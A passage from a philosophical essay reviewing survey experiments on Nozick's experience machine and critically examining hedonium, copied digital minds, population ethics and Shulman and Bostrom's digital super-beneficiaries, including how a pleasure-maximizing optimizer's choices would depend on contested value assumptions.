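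Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Richard Rowland, is that reversing the case doesn't remove the bias towards the status quo, but only makes it favour the machine. To avoid this, Weijers described a man called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his worst in reality. He now has to choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Respondents had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Because they were choosing for a stranger who had spent equal time in both, they had no status quo of their own to protect.

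In this version 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland gives the number of respondents as 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage better. Weijers attributes about 12 points of the rise to choosing for a stranger and another 12 to the divided life. He had found the second effect in a 2011 version, where 48% of 93 students chose the machine for a stranger with an ordinary past and 60% of 124 chose it for one with a divided past. Neither effect is as large as the 30% from the rough calculation. It also isn't obvious that people who choose differently for strangers are correcting a bias, since they may care less about what a stranger loses.

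### Loyalty to the people one knows

Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine also leaves everyone she has ever known. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss, which Nozick's original case treats differently, makes status quo bias look larger than it is. He tested a similar story on people of various backgrounds in two countries, stressing that returning to reality would mean starting over. In his sample, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's fourth version. The effect therefore isn't limited to one group of American students, but the result is consistent with both status quo bias and reluctance to lose friends, since people who stay keep both their habits and their friends.

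Smith also tried a version in which reality contains the same people and relationships as the machine. A person then gives up nothing by choosing reality, so her choice can't show how much she values it.

In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested whether people would be more willing to enter a machine if their loved ones had already done so. He recruited American adults online and offered each a permanent place in a private machine. Life there would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life, free of illness and disability, and populated by improved but unreal versions of the people they loved. Of 140 people, 42% thought that accepting would be best for themselves. He told 101 others that their family, friends and dependents had all moved into separate machines and would be out of contact whatever they decided, and 68% of this group accepted.

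A shift of 26 points is far larger than chance would produce in samples of this size, but its implications for hedonism are less clear. Weijers's extra sentence makes the real life much lonelier, so a hedonist would expect more people to leave it. But both offers included the feeling of their family's company, so people who would have refused the first and accepted the second had no reason to refuse the first if that feeling were all they wanted. Many of them apparently wanted the actual people. Someone who prefers her real brother to a perfect imitation of him cares about part of reality, though she may care very little about the rest.

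People may also refuse to plug in out of duty to others. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on their families, though the philosophers in Löhr's study show how hard people find that. In both of Weijers's surveys, respondents who described their relationships as supportive were more willing to plug in after he controlled for other traits, which would be surprising if loyalty was keeping people out. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept the first offer. But Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the links he found probably arose by chance.

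### The same pleasure in both lives

In the experiments so far, people are offered more pleasure in exchange for reality. In 2006, Crisp proposed keeping the amount of pleasure the same. In one life, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. In the other, she has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for her, but most people seem to think the first is better. Eden Lin defended this kind of comparison in 2016. Because the lives differ only in their relation to reality, a preference for the status quo can't affect the answer, and readers don't have to say whether they would plug in.

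Crisp's comparison resembles Shelly Kagan's older case of a deceived businessman, who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, though they are all pretending for their own gain. Nozick similarly thinks that few of us would wish our children a life of great satisfaction that depended on deceptions they never discovered.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested the equal-pleasure version on 81 people recruited online. He changed Boris's story so that half of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality, and his future would be equally happy in either. Seventy-three people (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or still thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

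Rowland thinks this explains Weijers's result too. Many of the 54.5% who chose the machine for Boris may believe that contact with reality is good for people but that a very large amount of pleasure is better still. De Brigard's students fit this description, since far more of them chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. If Rowland is right, choosing the machine does not show that someone accepts hedonism.

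His questionnaire had only two boxes, however, and a convinced hedonist would have wanted a third for "it makes no difference". Rowland answers that he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said she would have ticked that box. He adds that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, but they didn't.

The even split would occur only if those people were certain of hedonism. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability q that contact with reality adds r units of value to a life, and the machine offers d extra units of pleasure. Reality has the higher expected value whenever q × r is greater than d. In Rowland's case d is 0, so even a person who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose reality. If r is 10 and q is 1%, she should choose the machine once it offers more than 0.1 extra units of pleasure. Critics call this the freebie problem.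 Rowland's 90% could therefore include many near-hedonists, although most participants wrote that reality matters in itself, which near-hedonists would be unlikely to say.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different objection to equal-pleasure comparisons. Crisp's novelist and scientist does some good in the world, while her twin in the machine does none. People may see that the first life is morally better and wrongly conclude that it is better for the person living it. Rowland told participants to consider only what is best for Boris, but, as with duties to family, we can't assume that they did. The objection is harder to apply to Kagan's businessman, because he can do the same useful work whether or not his family loves him. People may instead be reacting to the bad behavior of those around him. Still, it would be a coincidence if a different moral consideration misled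 people into the same judgment in each case. The simpler explanation is that people think being deceived is bad for the person deceived.

### Closeness to an artificial partner

Nobody can yet offer volunteers an experience machine, but artificial conversation partners already replace one of the goods it would imitate. In a 2026 study from Freiburg, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. People's beliefs about their partner changed how close they felt, and the quality of the AI's conversation was evidently not the obstacle.

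A hedonist can explain this. If knowing that a partner is artificial spoils the feeling of closeness, people have a reason to avoid artificial partners that has nothing to do with the value of reality. That reason disappears in Nozick's machine, where the user never knows. Nozick would reply that people want someone to be there, and feel close because they think someone is. Closeness ratings fit both accounts, so a better test would be to tell people afterwards that their partner was an AI and ask whether the friendship they thought they had was still good for them.

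### Which part of the verdict is stable

When two lives feel the same, most people judge the real one to be better. This is the closest thing to a stable verdict in the literature on the machine. It appears in Rowland's experiment, in Crisp's comparison and in the reactions that Nozick and Kagan expect to deceived lives, and status quo bias can't easily explain it. But Rowland tested one wording on 81 people and didn't let them call the lives equal. The evidence also shows only which life people prefer, not whether they would give up a minute of pleasure for it or decades.

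When the machine offers much more pleasure, the share of people who would plug in varies with the version of the case. It was 16% for Nozick's original, about a third for the clearer version, 54.5% for Boris with his divided past, and 68% for people whose families had already gone. Some of these changes, such as the loss of a family, alter what is at stake, so a sensible person may answer differently. But the divided past should make no difference to which future is better for Boris, and it still changed the answers by 12 points in both years, so by that test the verdict is unstable. The near-even split over Boris might also reflect a real division between people who rank pleasure first and people who rank reality first.

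The philosophers' 77% is also an unstable answer, despite being a large majority. It comes from a single wording of a case that philosophers learn as students, and Löhr's philosophers changed their answers when the case changed. Nearly everyone seems to value reality to some degree, but the experiments don't establish how much pleasure it is worth to them. An optimizer would need to know this to choose between a real world and a far more pleasant simulated one, and people's answers vary with how the choice is presented.

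## Hedonium: matter arranged to produce pleasure

An experience machine simulates a convincing world for a particular person, which takes a great deal of computing power. If only her pleasure matters, an optimizer could save resources by removing both the world and the person. What would be left is called "hedonium". Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) introduced the word. It defines hedonium as computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) that is optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Dolorium is the equivalent for pain. Some people use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium, but according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, that word can also cover whatever else a utilitarian ultimately values, such as satisfied preferences.

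Hedonium differs from wireheading, which stimulates the reward circuits of an existing brain, for example through implanted electrodes. A wireheaded person still has memories and could be unplugged. *Wireheading Done Right* proposes a system to avoid the known pitfalls of present methods. The philosopher David Pearce doubts that constant stimulation is compatible with intelligence, because a mind that finds everything equally rewarding can't tell good news from bad. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he prefers moods that are always far better than today's but still rise and fall.

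Hedonium also differs from a vast population of happy people, which many utilitarians seem to picture as the best possible future.

### Why the best world might contain no people

The argument for hedonium has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. The value of a world is its total pleasure minus its total pain.
3. It makes no difference who feels the pleasure, or where or when.
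4. Matter and energy are limited, and an optimizer can rearrange them.
5. So the best world puts all its matter and energy into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per unit.

This argument doesn't mention people. Whether the best world contains any depends on how efficiently they produce pleasure, and they are probably inefficient. In a passage reproduced in *Hedonium*, a page of quotations, Nick Bostrom describes an AI that leaves out of its simulated minds every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate only reward circuitry, with no memory, perception, planning or language. It might also look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

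Suppose the optimizer has 1,200 units of energy and can run any of four programs, with these invented costs:

| Program | Energy per copy | Pleasure per copy | Copies | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life among other people | 100 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| A solitary life | 60 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| One happy afternoon, repeated | 20 | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Reward circuitry alone | 2 | 5 | 600 | 3,000 |

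A sociable life takes more energy to simulate than a solitary one because each simulated person needs a mental model of the others. It produces more pleasure than any other program on the list, but the least per unit of energy. One sociable life yields 10 units of pleasure, while the same energy could run 50 bare circuits, which would yield 250. The optimum therefore contains no sociable lives, although the optimizer's objective doesn't penalize them.

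The best arrangement depends on how pleasure grows with the size of a mind. Some hedonists expect it to grow faster than the resources a mind uses, and imagine a future of large, connected minds with very rich experiences. If a mind that uses c units of energy feels c^a units of pleasure, then n equal minds sharing a budget R feel a total of n × (R/n)^a, or R^a × n^(1−a). With a budget of 100 and a = 0.5, one mind feels 10 units and a hundred minds feel 100 in total. With a = 1.5, one mind feels 1,000 and a hundred minds still feel 100. The optimum is many tiny minds in the first case and a single enormous one in the second. Human-sized minds would be optimal only if pleasure per unit of energy happened to peak at human size, and evolution did not select brains for that.

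Shulman adds that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses. If a civilization spread through the galaxy and used a nontrivial share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, ordinary human and animal lives would contribute a negligible share of the total pleasure and suffering.

### Whether a bare circuit could feel anything

Bostrom's AI removes everything that its definition of pleasure does not require. If the definition is wrong, the AI may remove something necessary for pleasure and fill galaxies with circuits that feel nothing, which would be a failure by the hedonist's own standard.

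Nobody knows how much of a brain could be removed without losing the pleasure. Pearce points out that people rarely complain of losing their sense of self during orgasm, and mostly wish it lasted longer. This is some evidence that intense pleasure doesn't require a sense of self. But a person having an orgasm still has a complete working brain, so the example doesn't show that a circuit without one would feel the same, or feel anything.

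Pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require beliefs, plans and a sense of passing time. If so, a world optimized for pleasure would have to contain something like lives, but only as a means of producing pleasure. If engineers found a way to produce pleasure without these lives, a hedonist would have to approve of eliminating them. Anyone who would regret that must value lives for some other reason, whether or not pleasure turns out to require them.

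### Whether only pleasure counts

Most of Rowland's participants preferred a real life to an equally pleasant one in a machine. Hedonium lacks more than reality, since the machine's user at least seems to have friends and write novels, while a bare circuit could feel pleasure without enjoying anything in particular. So a person can consistently agree to enter the machine but reject hedonium.

*MichaelStJules's Shortform* compares hedonism to Goodhart's law because hedonism ignores the objects of our emotions. When a mother is overjoyed that her son has recovered from an illness, her joy is a good sign that something she cares about has gone well, but what she wanted was his recovery. On this account, hedonium produces enormous amounts of pleasure without any of the things, such as a son's recovery, that pleasure was a sign of.

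Pleasure can also lose its appeal without becoming weaker. One meditator reports learning to enter states of intense bodily pleasure at will. After about ten minutes the pleasure is as strong as ever, but the meditator is bored and tempted to do something less pleasant. A hedonist could answer that boredom is itself unpleasant and makes the state less pleasant overall, or that the meditator is being irrational. The first answer fits awkwardly with the meditator's report that the alternative is less pleasurable and brings no later benefit.

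Hedonists also have positive arguments. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Precis of The Feeling of Value* claims that we observe basic moral facts all the time, because we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer cite another argument, from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu. He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks looking inward at pleasure is an exception, so we should trust it and give up the rest.

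In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith (2022) rejects the idea that special access to pleasure's goodness can show that nothing else matters. Someone who attends to a pleasure may learn that it is good, but she can't learn from it that friendship has no value of its own, or that twice as much pleasure is always twice as good. The argument for hedonium depends on both claims.

*Lopsided Lives* (2017) lists De Lazari-Radek and Singer among hedonism's contemporary defenders. They have a better reply to the sense that hedonium is worthless. They can say, as with Crisp's novelist, that people are really judging how much good a life does for others. In our world, a being that enjoys itself and helps nobody seems selfish, but this would be no fault in hedonium if there were nobody left to help. Rawlette argues similarly in 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are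 the only things* that hedonism gives odd-sounding verdicts only in situations so unusual that the verdicts no longer seem strange. But readers who picture the hedonium universe in detail often find it strange, so this defence works only if they have failed to picture it properly.

*Hedonium is AI alignment* argues that people would want hedonium if they understood their own goals. In its central example, Jack has only ever used $1 bills, so he takes the bigger of two piles of money without noticing that the smaller one is made up of $100 bills. According to the paper, people make the same mistake when they prefer an ordinary middle-class life to an equally long one spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss, because they look for the usual signs of fulfilment and overlook fulfilment itself. But the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because Jack already agrees that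 he wants money, whereas the critic of hedonism denies that bliss is the only thing she wants.

### Adding up pleasure and repeating it

To choose between programs, an optimizer needs a unit of pleasure. In a reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) compares the problem with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without first deciding what counts as one unit of each. Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit. Knutsson replies that we might consider it cheating to build a machine that produces as many noticeable differences as possible, since the machine could score higher than a person without feeling anything we would recognize as greater pleasure.

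The same difficulty affects Shulman's guess that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. One commenter, Gwern, objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy and that pain is much easier to induce in a brain. Shulman answers that the link between pain and injury served an evolutionary function, and designers of artificial minds needn't copy it. Knutsson argues that neither can be right until someone specifies the units for measuring pleasure and pain.

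Even with a unit of measurement, the value of a world might not be the sum of the values of the experiences in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks readers to imagine a future that keeps everything people value except boredom. Its inhabitants could spend eternity replaying one highly optimized experience. He thinks such a future would have lost nearly all its value, although every moment would be as good as the best moment anyone has had.

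One reply treats boredom as a tool. An agent that has to explore or invent does badly if it keeps repeating itself, so evolution made repetition unpleasant. Hedonium has nothing to discover, so on this view it would lose nothing by repeating itself. *Against against boredom* objects that removing boredom would serve our feelings at the expense of our well-being, and that it is better to fill the world with interesting things.

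*Hedonium is AI alignment* tries to explain away the preference for variety. It compares ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach and five at a waterfall, where every second is equally enjoyable. The second option sounds better, but perhaps only because readers imagine a small thrill at the change of scene, which the stipulated enjoyment already includes. Readers can make this mistake, and the essay is right to warn about it. It also argues that value must be a simple sum, because a list of all the experiences in a world describes that world completely. This doesn't follow, because a complete list also shows whether the experiences are all alike, which matters to someone who values variety.

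Valuing variety would not be enough to bring people back. Suppose the best experience is worth 10 the first time and loses half its value with each repetition. The second time it is worth only 5, so the optimizer does better by switching to a different experience worth 9. The result is a huge collection of different pleasures, but they could all belong to minds that last only a moment and never meet anyone or finish anything.

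### Minds as containers

Many critics think the argument's mistake comes earlier, in the premise that it makes no difference who feels the pleasure. Hedonists seem to treat minds as containers for pleasure, so that an optimizer should replace people with containers that need fewer resources. For now, people and other animals are the only containers available, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve somebody's life. The critics conclude that pleasure has been a good proxy for happy lives, but will stop being one when engineers can produce it without giving anyone a happy life.

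Chappell's *Value Receptacles* distinguishes two kinds of utilitarian. Utility fundamentalists think happiness matters fundamentally, while welfarists think individuals do, and that happiness matters because it is good for them. This distinction answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness, but it may not rule out hedonium. If a circuit that feels pleasure for one second is an individual, its pleasure is good for it too.

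A utilitarian could add that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life. That would exclude hedonium, but the utilitarian would have to justify the restriction, probably by saying that something about lives matters besides pleasure. This restriction might also exclude the pleasures of animals that don't make plans or tell stories about themselves.

### Killing everyone to make room

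So far, the argument concerns only which world is best. Traditional utilitarians also think that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to a better outcome. In a case that Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be higher, perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* notes that, within a single life, the same reasoning favours replacing a man's love for his family with something that serves his welfare better.

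Chappell argues that utilitarians can object to the killing because death is bad partly for thwarting people's plans and projects, and this could outweigh a slight gain in happiness. The argument is weaker against hedonium, where the gain would be enormous. If each of eight billion deaths were as bad as the loss of a thousand happy lifetimes, the total would be eight trillion lifetimes, which is still very little compared with a galaxy of hedonium. A strict hedonist can't use this argument at all, because a sudden, painless death thwarts plans without making anyone suffer.

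Other replies rely on uncertainty and cooperation. A utilitarian who might be wrong about hedonism could leave one galaxy in a billion to the people who already exist, which would reduce the amount of hedonium by a billionth. Groups with different values also do better by trading than by fighting, so utilitarians have reason to commit in advance not to kill anyone.

Knutsson answers by imagining a dictator so powerful that he can ignore everyone who disagrees. His opponents suggest that even this dictator should worry about being in a simulation that tests him, or about what his choice implies about similar rulers elsewhere. Knutsson finds it troubling that the case against killing everyone should depend on speculative considerations that a new discovery might overturn. One defender of cooperation accepts that a convinced utilitarian would commit atrocities without these considerations, and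 says this gives everyone else a reason to keep such a person out of power.

### Would people reject hedonium without the killing?

Much of the horror at hedonium may be horror at mass murder. One way to test this is to imagine a variant in which nearly everyone is a utilitarian and people willingly make way for happier beings. One participant in the debate found this much less repugnant, because these people act on their own beliefs and don't necessarily harm anyone else.

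Pearce's version involves no deaths. He says the prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold", partly because people expect to lose themselves in it. Yet he thinks most would be indifferent if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium. He therefore suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the universe outside a small region, where people or their descendants live on in gradients of bliss.

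Indifference to turning a rock into hedonium supports hedonism less than it seems to. A hedonist should be delighted if the rock felt more bliss than everyone on Earth. Someone who is indifferent either doesn't believe that the rock feels anything or doesn't think its pleasure matters much. She might also stop being indifferent if the project expanded from one rock to a galaxy where people could have lived.

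Pearce gives no figures for either reaction. The hedonium entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, says only that some people consider a universe full of it good and others do not. The claim that people reject hedonium is therefore based largely on forum debates and related questions. The PhilPapers questions on well-being and the experience machine are similar, but neither asks whether pleasure by itself is worth creating.

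A direct survey would need to ask people to compare a galaxy of hedonium, in which nobody had died to make room, with an empty galaxy and then with one full of flourishing people. Someone might prefer the hedonium to the empty galaxy but still prefer the galaxy of people, however much more pleasure the hedonium contained. She would accept that pleasure has value without a person to enjoy it, but deny that it is the only thing of value.

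## Copying minds in large numbers

Someone who rejects hedonium might ask the optimizer for complete human lives instead. If minds can run on computers, the most efficient way to supply them may be to perfect one excellent life and run it a million times. It is unclear whether the result would have the value of a million lives or of one. The question has had no practical importance because no two people have ever been exactly alike.

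Many ordinary rules also assume that each person has one body. A census counts heads, an election gives each person one vote, and a debtor is one identifiable human being. Suppose a woman who owes $10,000 makes nine copies of herself, who all remember borrowing the money. If all ten owe the full amount, the lender can collect $100,000. If only the original owes it, she can give her savings to a copy and go bankrupt. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy is the same person as the original, but lawmakers would need a rule for counting copies either way.

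### One experience or two

If two brains match atom for atom and both are in severe pain, are there two experiences of pain or only one? Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first answer Duplication and the second, on which both brains produce the same experience, Unification. The two views agree on all the physical facts, but Bostrom argues that the dispute is more than verbal because the views have different consequences for ethics and for evidence.

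Bostrom's moral argument concerns someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so suffering gives her no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also add no pain if some other brain already happened to be in the resulting state. Bostrom finds this implausible. The implication is more extreme if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, because chance processes will then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can add any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience already exists.

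In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor named Bruno called this last argument "wishful thinking". He thought that ethics could still have a point even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. He is right that a view can be true even if it makes ethics pointless. But someone who gives more weight to common experiences is in effect still counting how often each one occurs, and so has much the same reason as Bostrom not to copy the brain in pain.

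The argument about evidence does not rely on moral intuitions. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some unlucky astronomers get a reading of 3.1 K through error or illusion. A reading of 2.7 K is still good evidence, because it would be rare if the true temperature were 3.1 K. Under Unification, however, each exact experience exists only once. Readings of 2.7 K and 3.1 K would then be equally common whatever the true temperature, so neither reading would be evidence for it. Bostrom accepts that a defender of Unification might avoid this result another way, but expects that way to be less natural than counting identical experiences separately.

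Bostrom holds that two identical brains have two separate experiences. The only philosopher he found who disagrees is Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece. If you start out as one of the brains, there is no moment at which you cross the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along, and eventually that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom answers that the swap may make it puzzling which brain is whose, but there are two brains at every moment, each with its own experience.

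Even if Unification is true, an optimizer could easily get around it by giving each copy a different memory of one breakfast, so that no two were identical. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in memory could make a world nearly a million times better. Someone who values variety could avoid this conclusion by giving less weight to minds the more similar they are, but would then need a measure of similarity.

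### Between one mind and two

If copying a mind creates a second experience, there should be an answer to when it begins. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise:

1. Current flows through the computer's copper wires.
2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of every wire. No current happens to cross it.
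3. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. The engineer pulls the two halves apart, leaving two complete computers that run the same program.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the halves are already independent before the engineer separates them, so the second mind must begin at step 3. Yet the current flows exactly as before. The insulation would make a difference only if something went wrong. Without it, current could flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other.

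The engineer could also insulate the computer one part at a time. If she doubles each component but joins the outputs of every pair, there is still one mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience. She then lets longer stretches of circuitry run separately before joining their outputs, until everything that produces, for example, the visual experience runs twice. Bostrom would say that the visual experience now exists twice and the rest of the mind once. His test is whether the separate stretch would have produced an experience on its own.

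The case is harder if the insulation leaks. Suppose signals can cross it at random, but by an extraordinary coincidence none do while the program runs. Bostrom suggests that a system may need some reliability to count as running a program, and reliability comes in degrees. The number of experiences might then be a fraction, such as 1.78, rather than one or two.

A single computer can raise the same problem. If its logic gates give the right output 99% of the time, it could complete the program perfectly by luck. An engineer could make the gates gradually less reliable until their outputs were random. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would suddenly vanish during this process, so he concludes that there could be 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two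 people do. He also considers saying that it is indeterminate whether the program runs, but thinks fractions would usefully make the concept of a mind more precise.

Few people will have a verdict on whether torturing 0.85 of a mind is better than torturing a whole one, but an optimizer that adds up welfare would need a figure for how bad each is. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats similar questions as open, such as whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels.

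### Total and average welfare

To compare worlds, an optimizer also needs a rule for combining the welfare of everyone in them. The total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. For example, World 1 might contain 1,000 exact copies of one mind, each at welfare 80, and World 2 might contain 500 different people, each at welfare 70.

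| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, counting every copy | 80,000 | 35,000 | World 1 |
| Total, counting duplicates once | 80 | 35,000 | World 2 |
| Average, counting every copy | 80 | 70 | World 1 |
| Average, counting duplicates once | 80 | 70 | World 1 |

The average view gives the same answer either way only because everyone in World 1 is identical. If one of the 1,000 were a different person at welfare 20, the average would be 79.94 counting every copy and 50 counting duplicates once. World 2 would then be better by the second method.

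Both views have consequences that many people reject even when no minds are copied. On the total view, 1,000 people at welfare 100 make a worse world than 100,001 people at welfare 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. On the average view, a world of ten people in extreme misery improves if a slightly less miserable eleventh person joins them.

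### How people judge populations

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report nine online experiments on such questions with 5,776 Americans. The imagined worlds contained ordinary people rather than copies. When one experiment let participants answer that a question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, fewer than 2% did, which suggests that most people have some judgment to report.

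Participants' judgments depended heavily on scale. They compared pairs of equally happy civilizations, one ten times as large as the other, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). The average rating was 5.1 when the sizes were 1,000 and 10,000, but only 3.7 when they were 1 billion and 10 billion. The larger civilization is always better on a strict total view and always equally good on a strict average view. Although the researchers had ruled out overcrowding and shortages, several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments. Like the students who worried that the experience machine would break down, they may have been judging a more realistic case than the one described.

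Another experiment tested the two views against each other by asking participants to compare 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with a larger but less happy population.

- They preferred 100,000 people at 90 to the smaller population.
- They were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 people were at 70.
- They preferred the smaller population when the 100,000 people were at 50, and still did when there were a billion of them.

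A billion people at happiness level 50 have 500,000 times as much total happiness as 1,000 people at level 100. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum average happiness, and that a larger population can't make up for falling short of it. But participants told to think hard gave more weight to total happiness than those told to follow their gut reaction.

Some participants also contradicted themselves. In the last experiment, one world contained 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The other contained the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to prefer the larger world, presumably because its average was better. The researchers then asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. The same participants said, on average, that it was bad. Of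 those who judged unhappy worlds, 35% favoured the better average in the concrete cases and the better total in the general question. An optimizer could exploit this inconsistency to justify creating people in agony by choosing how to phrase the question.

Wording also seems to affect how much happiness people think is needed to make up for suffering. When the two were equally intense, participants wanted about 62% of a population to be happy, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, before they thought it better for the world to exist than not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a ratio of about 100 to one when researchers asked people whether they would push a button to create a world. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, since people may well hold themselves to a higher standard when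 they would be responsible for the suffering.

David Reinstein, who wrote up two expert reviews of the experiments for The Unjournal, calls them a strong start but wants more work before anyone draws confident conclusions about what people think. Scott Alexander's *Survey Results: Suffering Vs. Oblivion* is less rigorous but comes closer to the repugnant conclusion. He asked his online followers to choose between 1 million happy beings and 100 trillion trillion miserable ones who don't quite wish they had never been born. The instructions told everyone to choose whatever would make them selfishly happier, which is a strange basis for ranking worlds. The 1,090 respondents were divided, and several complained that they couldn't make sense of being generally unhappy without wishing they had never been born.

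Researchers could test whether people value duplicate minds less than distinct ones by describing the same happy population to two groups and telling only one group that the minds are identical. If that group rated the world lower, the researchers could then ask how different the minds would have to be for the two groups' ratings to match.

### Beings who gain more than people do

Copies of human minds might not be the best use of an optimizer's resources either. Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He objected that if only total welfare matters, we should all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit thought it difficult to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, though it is easy to imagine millions of lives.

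In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could in several ways become "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They prefer this term to "utility monster" because they consider "monster" potentially offensive. Digital minds could reproduce far more quickly than people and cost less to keep alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would yield 120 times as much life.

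Each copied mind could also have a better life than a human. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human pains. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, they could design a mind whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. Objective-list theories count goods such as knowledge and friendship, which designed minds could have in superhuman amounts. All three standard theories of well-being therefore allow for super-beneficiaries, although they differ on which beings qualify.

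Speed is a less straightforward advantage. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one could experience a thousand years in one calendar year. But at moderate speeds, doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so the same hardware could instead run a thousand minds at human speed and produce the same total experienced time. Speed then mainly affects whether one individual gets all the years or many individuals share them.

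*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single being whose claims outweigh a human's with a multitude whose claims do so only collectively. The difference could well affect people's judgments. A creature that takes everyone's share seems monstrous, whereas copying ordinary minds produces a multitude, and a billion people who each need as much as anyone else present a problem familiar from famine relief.

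People who fear being outweighed by super-beneficiaries could decide not to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", which implies that nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. But Caviola's participants thought, on average, that adding one extremely happy person would improve a world, whether it was empty or already contained 10 billion people. Shulman and Bostrom add that Narveson's principle, taken strictly, gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

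Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish unless people were still useful. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving them 99.99% of resources and leaving 0.01% for humans, which on the total view is about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because advanced technology would create so much wealth. Total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold for 0.01% to match what humanity has today, so the division is attractive to a civilization spreading through space but would be disastrous for one still confined to Earth. It would also have to last, and humans might have no way to enforce it against a far larger and faster population.

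### Dividing votes and money

Copying could also overturn an election. Suppose a town votes 60 to 40, and one of the losers makes 21 copies of herself. If they all vote with her, her side wins by 61 to 60. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies could be required to share her vote with them. Each of the 22 would then have 1/22 of a vote, and the original result would stand. The same method solves the problem of the $10,000 debt, since each of the ten women could owe $1,000.

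Dividing the vote seems fair on the day of the copying, when the copies all think alike. Twenty years later they may have different jobs, friends and political opinions, and each could reasonably object to having 1/22 as much influence as her neighbour. Her objection is stronger under a principle Shulman and Bostrom discuss, that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They also propose testing restrictions on copying by asking whether people would accept similar restrictions on themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, they would probably accept quotas, or a requirement that parents set aside money for each child. Such rules would restrict the people who make copies, whereas the divided vote permanently penalizes the copies for somebody else's decision.

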